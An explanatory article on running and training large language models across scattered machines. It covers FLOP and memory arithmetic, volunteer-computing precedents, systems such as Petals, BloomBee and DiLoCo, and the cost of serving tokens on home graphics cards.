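# Distributed inference and distributed training as routes to broadly shared AI compute

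## What training and running a model require, and what it means to share them

Distributed training means building artificial intelligence (AI) models on machines in many places instead of in one large data centre, and distributed inference means running them that way. A large language model, the kind of AI model that writes text, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. Training means searching for good values for the weights, and inference means using the finished weights to produce an output.

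Models are usually trained and run in data centres that few organisations can afford to build. The largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a paper on what distributed training would mean for regulation. This concentration is convenient for governments because a few very large sites are easy to find and few companies control them. The start-ups that want to pool scattered machines see control by so few companies as the problem, and hope to build models that belong to everyone who helped. How far such pooling can go depends first on what a machine has to do to train a model and to run one.

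### One training step, one token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training and usually the largest, the model predicts each token of existing text from the ones before it. In each training step, the computer runs a new batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and gets a probability for every possible next token. It measures the error, which is large when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. Then it works back through the model (the backward pass) to find how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. These slopes make up the gradient. Finally, it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version, the new weight is w − αg, where w is the current weight, g is its slope, and α is a small number that sets the size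 of the move.

Inference consists only of repeated forward passes. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the model as a function f with weights θ. The function produces token k from the first k − 1 tokens, then token k + 1 from the sequence that now includes token k, and so on. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand passes, which must run in order because each one needs the token produced by the previous pass. The weights do not change during inference, so in an ordinary deployment one person's question does not affect the weights used to answer the next person's.

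### How much arithmetic each takes

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3, explains in its own accounts of training cost. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass costs twice as much, and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online guide, derives the reason. For every multiplication by a table of weights on the way forward, the way back needs two of the same size, one to find the slopes for those weights and one to carry the error back to the layer before. Two and four make six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave the resulting rules, and researchers still use them:

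- to train: about 6 × parameters × training tokens
- to run: about 2 × parameters, for each token

Covenant-72B makes a good worked example, since it is a model that scattered participants trained over the public internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give its exact size as 72,747,327,488 parameters and its training data as about 1.1 trillion tokens. So:

- to train: 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP
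- to run: 2 × 72.7 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.3 trillion, so training this model took as much arithmetic as producing that many tokens with it, or 3.3 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. A popular model may well produce that many answers in its lifetime, in which case inference takes as much arithmetic in total as training. But unlike training, which is one enormous job, inference consists of many small jobs, because each answer can be computed separately.

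These figures are rough. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training published models, puts the true factor between 5 and 8, which gives 4.0 to 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP for Covenant-72B. The rules also leave out part of the attention mechanism, which compares each token with others in the text and needs more computation as the text gets longer. By the formula in *How To Scale Your Model*, this omission is only about 3 per cent for Covenant-72B, which was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, but it would be serious with very long documents. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, the parameter count in the rules includes only the active weights, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

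Memory can also limit what a machine can do. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, needs about 24 milliseconds to read through its 80 gigabytes once, which limits a model of that size to roughly 42 tokens per second however fast the chip can multiply. At two bytes per weight, Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes, too much for one H100. Training needs considerably more memory, to hold the gradient and the running records that the training software keeps about each weight. Lidin and colleagues expected every participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are newer and larger than the H100.

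### Why separable work suits scattered machines

People were lending their computers to large calculations long before language models. SETI@home, which began in 1999, searched recordings from radio telescopes for signals from other civilisations. Its software cut each recording into 256 narrow frequency bands, cut those into pieces 107 seconds long, and sent the pieces to more than 100,000 home computers, according to *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025). Neighbouring pieces overlapped by about 20 seconds. The longest signals of interest lasted about 13 seconds, so each would fall wholly inside at least one piece, and the home computers never needed to exchange results. The pieces were also small for the amount of computation they required. *Building a scalable global data processing pipeline for large astronomical photometric datasets* (2015) reports that about 350 kilobytes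 could keep a computer busy for several hours.

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, was harder to start because there is no obvious way to divide a long simulation. Its researchers first had to invent methods for breaking one into shorter simulations that could run completely independently. A volunteer's machine then contacted the project's servers only at the beginning and end of each piece, tens of minutes to a few days apart (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*).

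David Anderson, who led SETI@home, wrote in *Going public* (Anderson, 2004) that a task suits public computing if it divides into independent parts and each part involves a lot of computing for little data. In *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019), which describes the software behind many such projects, he warned that volunteer computing does badly with work that needs extreme amounts of memory.

Inference passes the first of these tests easily. Different users' questions are independent, so two machines on different continents can each hold a copy of the weights and answer one question without exchanging data. A question and its answer are a few kilobytes of text. The obstacle is memory, because the computers in Anderson's survey of volunteers averaged 11.4 gigabytes and Covenant-72B needs 145. Either the model must be small, or several machines must each hold part of it and exchange data for every token.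 Even then, the group of machines serving one user doesn't need to coordinate with the group serving another.

Training fails the test of independence. Suppose two nodes start from identical weights and learn from different texts. After one step each has a gradient that fits the weights it started from, and if each simply applies its own, there are now two slightly different models. Left alone, they drift further apart, and the owners end up with two models that have each seen half the data, where they wanted one that has seen all of it. So the nodes average. With R nodes, the shared update is

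new weights = old weights − α × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

and every node applies the same one. But the gradient contains one number for every weight, which makes it as large as the model. At two bytes per number, a Covenant-72B participant with the upload speed that Lidin and colleagues assumed, 110 megabits per second, would need almost three hours to send a single gradient. The computing for one step took about 40 seconds.

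Raw computing power was therefore never the main obstacle. At their peak in 2020, Folding@home's volunteers supplied about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough in theory to do all of Covenant-72B's arithmetic in under six days. Kryś and colleagues rightly caution against such conversions, since training is a very different workload from protein simulation. Much of the difference is that training must keep the copies of the model in agreement.

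That agreement can be looser than the formula suggests. Nodes can exchange updates less often, or send them whenever they are ready without waiting for slower nodes. But Luo and colleagues note that copies of the model then drift apart between exchanges, and that a late update is applied to weights that have changed since it was computed. They say accuracy in large models falls quickly once updates are more than a few steps late.

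Reinforcement learning, which developers often use after pretraining, is much more like inference than other training is. The model produces many attempts at a problem, and a program scores them before the weights change. Kryś and colleagues put the ratio of forward to backward passes as high as 1,000 to 1. A node that only produces attempts can send back text and scores, which are small, but it still has to receive the new weights from time to time.

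### What "distributed" and "decentralised" mean

Writers on the subject use both words loosely, and Kryś and colleagues proposed a firmer distinction. For them, training is distributed when it runs on physically distant machines under one central coordinator, and decentralised when a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates the work. They set out the possibilities on a grid:

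| | One location | Several locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised (Grok 3) | Distributed (GPT-4.5) |
| Many parties | Hypothetical, no example | Decentralised (INTELLECT-1) |

xAI trained Grok 3 at one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. INTELLECT-1 is a model with 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect and a group of contributors trained together over the internet.

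The distinction matters because the two kinds of scattered training have opposite effects. A company that trains across several sites, all with its own machines, can get around the limits on how much electricity one site can draw. Kryś and colleagues expect this to strengthen the companies that already lead.

The right-hand column is less clear-cut than it looks, though. The definition of "decentralised" requires both many owners and no coordinator, and INTELLECT-1 clearly meets only the first condition. Lidin and colleagues point out that its contributors had to be on an approved list. Covenant-72B had no such list, and anyone with the hardware could join, but a validator still scored the contributions and chose which ones counted in each round. Luo and colleagues propose a system in which universities supply the machines and a single server holds the official copy of the weights. They mostly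 call this "federated", a word they use for training in which the data stay with their separate owners, and keep "distributed" as the general term. Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised.

From here on, "distributed" means that the machines are in several locations, whoever owns them, so GPT-4.5 and INTELLECT-1 both count. "Decentralised" refers to ownership and control. A network is more decentralised when more independent parties own its machines and any single party has less control over the whole.

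### Four things that people can share

"Sharing AI" can mean at least four things: sharing the use of a model, ownership of the hardware that runs it, possession of its weights, or decisions about what to train, on which data, and what the finished model may do. Any of these can be shared without the others.

A free chatbot may give millions of people access to a model, but no ownership or control of it. The company owns or rents the chips, keeps the weights, sets the rules, and can replace the model or close an account whenever it likes.

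Someone who downloads an open-weight model to a laptop has much more. The machine and the copy of the weights are theirs, the developer has no practical way of taking the copy back, and they can retrain the model if the machine is powerful enough. But they had no say in how the developer trained the model, they cannot make the developer release the next one, and they can use only models that fit on the laptop. Kryś and colleagues similarly argue that releasing open weights does not by itself spread the capability widely, because running a large model for many people still takes specialised chips, most of them in data centres.

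A person who rents a chip from a cloud company can load any weights they have or train their own model, so they make most of the decisions while the rental lasts. But the cloud company owns the hardware and can raise the price or end the contract. Kryś and colleagues regard access to such chips as a concrete point at which governments can intervene, which is reassuring or worrying depending on the government and its aims.

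SETI@home volunteers shared their hardware and had a small say in how it was used. In 2004 Anderson hoped that public computing would shift some control over research from funding agencies to the public, since a volunteer could give, say, 60 per cent of a computer's time to climate research and 40 per cent to the search for extraterrestrial signals. But volunteers could choose only between projects, while the scientists decided what to look for within each one. A volunteer who disagreed could do little except stop contributing to that project.

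## How models can be run on many people's machines

Models can be run on many people's machines in three ways. Each user can run a whole model at home. A network can send each request to a participant whose machine holds a whole model. Or several participants can each hold some of the layers of one large model and pass every token through all their machines in turn. Which of these is possible depends mostly on how much memory the model needs.

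### A whole model on the user's own machine

A graphics card does most of the computation when someone runs a model at home, because its memory is much faster than the computer's ordinary memory. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card sold for gaming, has 24 gigabytes of memory and reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight takes up 16 gigabytes. As with the H100, reading the weights limits the speed. The card needs about 16 milliseconds to read them for one token, but at more than 100 trillion FLOP per second, it finishes the arithmetic in under 0.2 milliseconds.

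Memory size is an even harder limit. BLOOM-176B, for example, is an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) calculates that an RTX 3070, an older gaming card, has enough raw computing power to produce one of the model's tokens in less than a second. But the card has 8 gigabytes of memory and the weights take up 352, so it would take 44 cards just to hold the model.

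Quantisation helps with both limits by storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and quicker to read. At 4 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion parameters shrinks to 4 gigabytes, and the RTX 4090's ceiling for a single user rises from about 60 tokens per second to about 250. Some quality may be lost, though Borzunov and colleagues found almost no loss at 8 bits. BLOOM's average score on three benchmarks was 70.3 at 8 bits and 70.1 at 16 bits. The loss seems to be a little greater at 4 bits. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by having other machines judge pairs of answers. The 8-bit version won 54 per cent of its comparisons, and two 4-bit versions won 49 and 47 per cent.

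The weights alone need roughly this much memory, in gigabytes:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| Covenant-72B | 145 | 73 | 36 |
| BLOOM-176B | 352 | 176 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 1,342 | 671 | 336 |

The card also needs room for the attention cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. After allowing for this cache, a 24-gigabyte card can hold a model of about 10 billion parameters at 16 bits or about 30 billion at 4 bits. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 4B and 8B on the RTX 4090 and the older RTX 3090. Those models date from 2025, but the same calculation applies to any open-weight model of late 2026. Covenant-72B would need two 24-gigabyte cards even at 4 bits.

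Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. At 8 bits, a machine serving one user reads about 37 gigabytes per token instead of 671, so the model runs much faster than its size suggests. But the next token may need different weights, so the machine has to keep all 671 gigabytes ready. The design therefore helps someone with plenty of slow memory far more than someone with a small, fast graphics card.

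A model that doesn't fit in a graphics card's memory can still run by offloading, in which the computer keeps the weights in ordinary memory or on a disk and copies them to the card a layer at a time. This is very slow for conversation. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) calculated that OPT-175B, a model about the size of BLOOM, would take at best 11 seconds per token, because all 350 gigabytes of its weights have to cross a connection that carries 31.5 gigabytes per second.

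### Sending each request to a machine that holds the whole model

A home machine is idle for most of the day but at times may get more requests than it can handle. A network can pass requests from busy machines to idle ones. The prompt and the answer each cross the network once, so a delay of 50 milliseconds each way adds a tenth of a second in total.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes one such design, the Open Inference Market. A graphics card owner, called a worker, publishes an offer listing the hardware, the models it can run, the hours and the price. A gateway matches each request to a worker that already has the right model loaded, since loading one takes time. The worker returns the answer and is paid after a delay, during which an auditor may run the request again to check that the worker used the right model. The worker's machine only makes outgoing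 connections to a relay, so workers don't have to open their home networks to strangers.

Home machines go to sleep and lose their connections. If three machines hold the same model and each is available 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are unavailable at once is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Lin and Zhang warn that real failures are correlated, so this estimate is optimistic. A power cut can take out a whole neighbourhood, and many owners will want their gaming cards back on the same evening. Lin and Zhang suggest spreading copies across separate power and network areas, and keeping some dependable machines in reserve.

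Wang and colleagues' system, WWW.Serve, has no central gateway. Each node keeps its own list of which others are online and regularly compares it with a few of them, so news of arrivals and departures spreads through the network. An overloaded node passes a request to another node chosen at random, with nodes that have staked more credits proportionally more likely to be chosen. Nodes earn credits by serving other nodes' requests and spend them when they pass on their own requests.

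The tests of WWW.Serve, which routes requests between machines, used four to eight nodes running models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The hardware ranged from single RTX 3090s to a group of four A100s, which are data-centre chips. The requests were mathematics problems with long answers, and each node had busy and quiet periods. When every node served only its own users, the average request took between 200 and 241 seconds across the four set-ups. WWW.Serve cut this by 8 to 28 per cent and came within 4 per cent of a central scheduler in every case. This is good evidence that the routing works, at least on a small scale and with a shared ledger instead of the chain of records that the full design requires. The gain came from using idle machines, and the network doesn't make any one machine generate text faster.

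Gaming cards did reasonably well in a separate test with Qwen3 8B. Nodes with an RTX 4090 served 1,195 requests and those with an RTX 3090 served 1,088, compared with 1,717 for nodes with an A100.

BeeNet is a live network of this kind. Its operator claims to admit independent owners, send them suitable requests and pay them 70 per cent of the price. Lin and Zhang sent it 32 requests in October 2026 and got an answer to every one. But every response carried the same RTX 4090 label, and they concluded that they could not tell from the test how independent owners' machines perform. They also could not verify the operator's account of how the system works internally.

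### Splitting one model across several machines

Petals was the system that showed how volunteers could run a model too large for any of their own machines. It uses pipeline parallelism, in which each node holds a run of consecutive layers. Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta that Borzunov and colleagues ran this way in 2023, makes a convenient example. It has 80 layers, so four nodes could hold 20 each, which is about 9 gigabytes per node at 4 bits. A token then travels as follows:

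1. The user's computer looks up the latest token in a table and gets a list of 8,192 numbers, called the hidden state.
2. It sends the list to the first node, which runs it through layers 1 to 20. The numbers change, but there are still 8,192 of them. The node also adds to its attention cache.
3. The first node sends the new list to the second, which applies layers 21 to 40, and so on to the fourth.
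4. The fourth node returns the list to the user's computer, which converts it into probabilities and picks the next token. That token then makes the same trip.

The messages are tiny. A message of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each is 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes, and a connection of 60 megabits per second (Mbps) sends it in 2.2 milliseconds.

But even a tiny message takes time to arrive. Suppose the delay between any two of these machines is 50 milliseconds. Each token makes five hops (to the first node, three times between nodes, and back to the user), so the delays add up to 250 milliseconds, and sending the data takes another 11. That allows at most 3.8 tokens per second, before counting the nodes' computing time. An answer of a thousand tokens would take more than four minutes. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), which calculates the cost of serving models on data-centre hardware,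 treats even 6 tokens per second as below reading speed.

Doubling the bandwidth saves only about 5 of the 261 milliseconds, while halving the delay nearly doubles the speed. Borzunov and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a Petals network of 12 servers running BLOOM-176B. Cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 Mbps left a single user's speed at 1.24 tokens per second, but raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 cut it to 0.57.

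The delay recurs with every new token because each one depends on the one before. The prompt's tokens are all known in advance, so they can go through the layers together. Data centres often use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer between several chips that work on it simultaneously. The chips must exchange data at least once per layer. With 80 layers and 50 milliseconds per exchange, one token would take at least 4 seconds, so networks that run over the internet give each machine whole layers instead.

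A volunteer's machine may also switch off in the middle of an answer, losing its attention cache. If the user had to start again each time, a long answer might never finish on a large network of unreliable machines. In Petals, the user's computer therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage. When a node goes offline, the user's computer finds another with the same layers and sends it the copy, which the new node uses to rebuild the cache. In the example above, a thousand tokens of history would be 16 megabytes and take a little over 2 seconds to send.

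In their real-world test, Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM-176B on 14 servers in Europe and North America, most of them with gaming cards, and measured 0.83 tokens per second for one user. Offloading on a single A100 reached at most 0.18. Splitting the model across servers was useful mainly for people waiting for an answer, because the single A100 was nearly as fast for bulk work. With 64 texts going through the model together, the 14 servers processed 179 tokens per second and the A100 processed up to 170.

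### Why a slow network can still serve many users

The network can do much more in total than it can do for one person. If a node collects hidden states from several users and sends them together, they all share the same 50-millisecond delay. Leaving out computing time, one round takes

number of hops × (delay + users × size of hidden state / bandwidth)

With 32 users, the data for each hop take 70 milliseconds to send. Five hops take 5 × (50 + 70) = 600 milliseconds and produce 32 tokens, or 53 per second. That is 14 times the total for one user, although each person gets only 1.7 tokens per second.

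The nodes can increase total throughput further by keeping several groups of tokens in progress at once. While one group is on its way to the second node, the first node can start on another. With enough groups in progress, the slowest connection or node limits total throughput, rather than the delay. A 60 Mbps connection can carry about 460 of these hidden states per second. Latency therefore determines the speed for each user, but the number of users the network can serve depends on bandwidth and computing power.

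Batching helps inside a single machine too, because the chip can read a weight once and use it for every sequence in the batch. When Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM-176B on one machine with eight A100s, it produced 4.2 tokens per second for one sequence and a total of 100.6 for 32 at once. Each of the 32 still got 3.1 tokens per second, only about a quarter less than a sequence running alone. Memory limits the size of the batch, because every user needs a separate attention cache. For a model the size of GPT-3, the cache for one 2,048-token conversation is 9.6 gigabytes.

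### What later systems changed

The developers of two later systems, Parallax and BloomBee, tried to lose less time between nodes. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARALLAX*, concentrated on which machine should hold which layers. Their scheduler first divides the machines into complete copies of the model. It avoids splitting a copy between distant regions and uses as few machines per copy as it can, since each extra machine adds a hop. More copies can serve more users, but may need longer chains, and the scheduler weighs the two with a score:

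score = kᵃ / (computing time + average machines per copy × delay per hop)

Here k is the number of copies, and a controls how strongly the scheduler favours more copies. Then, for each request, the scheduler finds the fastest path through all the layers, using measurements that the nodes publish every second or two. The path can combine the early layers of one copy with the later layers of another. With 256 graphics cards, the first calculation took under 9 milliseconds and the second under 7.

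Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) extended Petals to create BloomBee, which they describe in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*. They first split LLaMA-30B across three RTX 5090 gaming cards and measured the share of time spent on communication. It was 18 per cent inside a data centre and 57 per cent when the machines were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

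BloomBee can move attention caches to ordinary memory, which leaves room for more layers on each card and so needs fewer hops. It also splits a batch into smaller groups so that a node can compute one while sending another. Finally, it compresses the hidden states without changing any number in them. Each 16-bit number consists of two bytes, and the first bytes of different numbers repeat more often, so the software groups them together before compressing. In the tests on LLaMA-30B this reduced each message from 416 to 313 kilobytes. (Petals rounds the numbers to 8 bits, which halves the message but alters it slightly.)

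| System and model | Machines | Network | Measured speed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, BLOOM-176B | 14 servers, mostly gaming cards | Europe and North America, 100–1,000 Mbps | 0.83 tokens/s for one user | Offloading on one A100: 0.18 |
| Parallax, Qwen3-32B | Five RTX 5090 and two RTX 4090 machines | Data centres about 10 ms apart | 0.40 requests/s | HexGen: 0.11 |
| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B | Three RTX 5090s | Emulated, 20 Mbps | 67 tokens/s for 32 requests | Petals: about 38; Helix: about 46 |
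| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B | One A100 and two gaming cards | California, New Jersey and Canada, 280–643 Mbps | 108 tokens/s for 32 requests | Petals: 89; Helix: 66 |

HexGen and Helix are earlier systems for running models on mixed hardware. The table shows Parallax's best result; its average gain in throughput over HexGen was 1.58 times. Tong and colleagues call their machines "volunteer nodes", but the machines were in data centres, with a 10-millisecond delay that is much shorter than many home users would have. Their test is therefore better evidence for the scheduler than for volunteer computing.

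BloomBee's gains are larger on slower connections. At 20 Mbps, compression alone raised throughput by 18 per cent, splitting the batch by 40 per cent, and both together by 76 per cent. At 500 Mbps neither helped with this model, and the software switched them off. Shared between 32 requests, 108 tokens per second is only 3.4 each, close to the 3.8 in the worked example. Chen and colleagues accept this speed and intend BloomBee for work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing a large set of documents overnight.

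Speculative decoding should in principle shorten the user's wait. A small model on the user's computer guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one trip through the network. Suppose the computer sends eight candidates and three are usable. In the earlier example, each hop would take 50 + 8 × 2.2 = 67 milliseconds, and the user would get about 9 tokens per second instead of 3.8.

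With 32 users, though, the extra candidates multiply an already large message. Each hop would take 609 milliseconds, and total throughput would fall from 53 to about 31 tokens per second. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in practice. Even after BloomBee had discarded the least promising guesses, speculation raised throughput by 12.5 per cent on a 45,000 Mbps link but lowered it from 95 to 75 tokens per second at 250 Mbps.

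### What it costs to produce a million tokens

Someone who already owns a graphics card may regard electricity as the only cost of sharing it. Lin and Zhang calculate that a card drawing 350 watts, with electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, costs 0.35 × 0.08 = $0.028 per hour to run, however many tokens it produces. They calculate the owner's income from BeeNet's published prices, which come to $0.08 per million output tokens. The owner receives 70 per cent of that, or $0.056.

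| Tokens per second | Hours per million tokens | Electricity per million | Income per million | Left over per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | $0.078 | $0.056 | −$0.008 |
| 400 | 0.69 | $0.019 | $0.056 | $0.05 |
| 1,600 | 0.17 | $0.005 | $0.056 | $0.29 |

A card serving one request at a time is assumed to generate 100 tokens per second, and at that speed its owner loses money. The owner breaks even at about 139 tokens per second, and at 1,600 the income is eleven times the cost of the electricity. The hardware and the price are the same at all three speeds, so whether the owner makes money from sharing the card depends on batching.

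A card needs enough customers to fill a batch. If one request runs at 100 tokens per second, the card needs at least 16 simultaneous requests, all for the same model, to reach 1,600 tokens per second. Lin and Zhang therefore see gathering demand as the gateway's main task. In a small network with many owners and few users, most cards would perform as in the first row of the table or sit idle.

At an electricity price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the break-even point rises to about 350 tokens per second. The calculation assumes that power draw stays at 350 watts, but *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that batching can increase total energy use while lowering the energy per token.

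Electricity is also only one of the costs. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) compares distributed with centralised inference using a fuller formula, which adds the cost of hardware, networking, operations, security, failed requests and payments to providers, then divides the total by the number of completed requests. The largest cost missing from the home owner's sum is probably the card itself. Chen and colleagues priced their graphics cards at $0.56 per hour, based on what specialised cloud companies charge. The owner in the BeeNet example takes in only $0.32 per hour, even at 1,600 tokens per second, which is enough to justify running a card that would otherwise sit idle but not buying one.

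Data centres depend on batching even more. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* gives these costs for DeepSeek-R1, including the purchase of the hardware and electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour:

- about $21 per million tokens on one machine with eight chips, serving 16 users at 17 tokens per second each
- $9.41 on the same machine with 100 users, each getting only 6 tokens per second
- $0.26 on a cluster of 96 chips

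Much of this gap comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Different users' tokens use different parts of the model, so a chip processing a small batch has to read many weights that are used for only one or two people. A large cluster has enough users to keep every part of the model busy, and connections fast enough to send each token to the right chip. Machines in people's homes have too few users and connections that are too slow to do the same.

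Customers pay more than these costs. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) records that DeepSeek's listed peak price for its V4 Pro model on 23 September 2026 was $3.96 per million output tokens and $1.32 per million input tokens. The output price is about fifty times BeeNet's $0.08, but it buys a different product, because V4 Pro is far too large for a home card. A fairer comparison would use the same small model in both places. If the $0.26 for DeepSeek-R1 fell in proportion to the number of active weights, a model with 8 billion parameters would cost a large data centre about $0.06 per million tokens, hardware included. This crude estimate suggests that owners of home cards have little room to undercut a busy data centre, and then only because they don't count the price of the card.

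Old hardware may offer more compute for the money. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports on 128 second-hand V100s, a data-centre chip from 2017, which cost $7,680 in total. On a model with 8 billion parameters, they had about 3.6 times the throughput of one new $75,000 B200, or about 35 times as much per dollar of hardware. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the advantage fell to 3.2 times per dollar, probably in part because the old chips have to divide the larger model between them. These comparisons leave out electricity, of which 128 old chips use a lot, and all the V100s were in one place.

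Splitting a model over the internet is more expensive. In Chen and colleagues' test of LLaMA-30B at 20 Mbps, moving the attention caches to ordinary memory let two cards do the work of three and nearly doubled output per dollar of hourly rent, to 41.8 tokens per second. That still comes to about $6.60 per million tokens, more than DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro, a much larger and newer model.

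## How a model can be trained on many people's machines

Home internet connections are far too slow for ordinary data parallelism, in which nodes exchange a full gradient after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the calculation for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per number, one gradient is about 21.5 trillion bits. A node with a 60 Mbps connection would need about eight days to send its own gradient and receive the average. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 63 million tokens per step, takes about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

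On the same connection, a model could have at most about 600 million parameters if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes. Larger models need some combination of fewer exchanges, smaller messages, and exchanges that run while the chips keep computing. If the model is too big for a participant's machine, the nodes also have to split it up.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each node train alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. One round works like this:

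1. Every node starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each node takes H ordinary training steps on its own data and ends up with slightly different weights, θᵣ.
3. Each node calculates how far its weights have moved, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
4. The nodes average these differences, and every node makes the same update: new θ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two nodes move it to 0.94 and 0.98. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04, so with α = 1 both nodes continue from 0.96. DiLoCo also uses momentum, so a weight that moves in the same direction round after round moves further each time.

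Epoch AI reports that Douillard and colleagues could take up to 500 local steps per round with only a small loss in quality, which let them exchange 500 times less data. Some quality is lost because the copies of the model drift apart, and their average isn't quite the model that one machine would have produced from all the data.

### Making each update smaller

Quantisation works on updates as well as on weights. INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged 8-bit numbers, a quarter of the usual size. Luo and colleagues also quantise updates in their system for universities. Their software finds the smallest and largest numbers in an update, maps everything between them to 8-bit or 16-bit integers, and gives the most common integers the shortest codes.

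Sparsification saves much more by leaving out most of the update. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest in each block. The node sends 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, since 2¹² = 4,096. For one block this gives:

- full update: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
- compressed update: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

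The compressed version is 146 times smaller, and positions take up most of it. Lidin and colleagues calculate that a perfect code would need only about 7.4 bits per position, but they found that getting close to that took too much extra work.

If a node simply discarded the other 98 per cent of its update, it would lose changes that are small but steady. It therefore keeps what it didn't send and adds it to the next update, a technique known as error feedback:

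- sent = compressed version of (0.95 × old leftover + new change)
- new leftover = 0.95 × old leftover + new change − sent

For example, a weight might change by 0.01 every round in a block where only totals above 0.05 make the top 64. The leftover grows to 0.01, 0.0195, 0.0285, 0.0371 and 0.0452 over the first five rounds. In the sixth round the total reaches 0.053, and the node sends it. Most of the change arrives, though late and slightly reduced by the factor of 0.95.

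### Exchanging while training continues

INTELLECT-1's chips computed for about 38 minutes and then stood idle for about 8 minutes during each exchange, so they were working 82 per cent of the time. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of the method, divides the weights into groups and exchanges one group at a time while the node keeps training. According to Epoch AI, combining this with local steps and 4-bit numbers reduces the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

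If a node keeps training while it waits for an average, its weights will have changed by the time the average arrives, and overwriting them would erase that progress. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) solves this by applying the average as a correction. Suppose a node sends a weight of 1.00 and trains its own copy to 0.99 before an average of 0.97 comes back. The node adds the difference between the average and what it sent, −0.03, to its current weight and continues from 0.96.

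### What is left of the 5,000 years

Running 500 local steps per round reduces the 235,000 updates to 470 exchanges, and 146-fold compression shortens each exchange from eight days to 82 minutes. Total communication time falls from 5,000 years to about 27 days, some of which could overlap with computing.

That figure is too optimistic in several ways. In SparseLoCo, each node downloads the update of every other selected node, not just one average. With 20 nodes, the 19 downloads in each round would take about 13 hours at 60 Mbps, or about 250 days over the whole run. At 500 Mbps, the download speed that Lidin and colleagues assumed, the downloads for the whole run would take about 30 days.

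The two savings may not combine well. Covenant-72B's participants synchronised every 30 steps, and on that schedule the 27 days become more than 440. Covenant-72B is also only about a ninth of the size of the model in the calculation, which has 671 billion parameters and is too large for any home machine to hold, let alone train. Epoch AI warned that developers had not yet tested many of these methods at scale or together, and expected some to fail.

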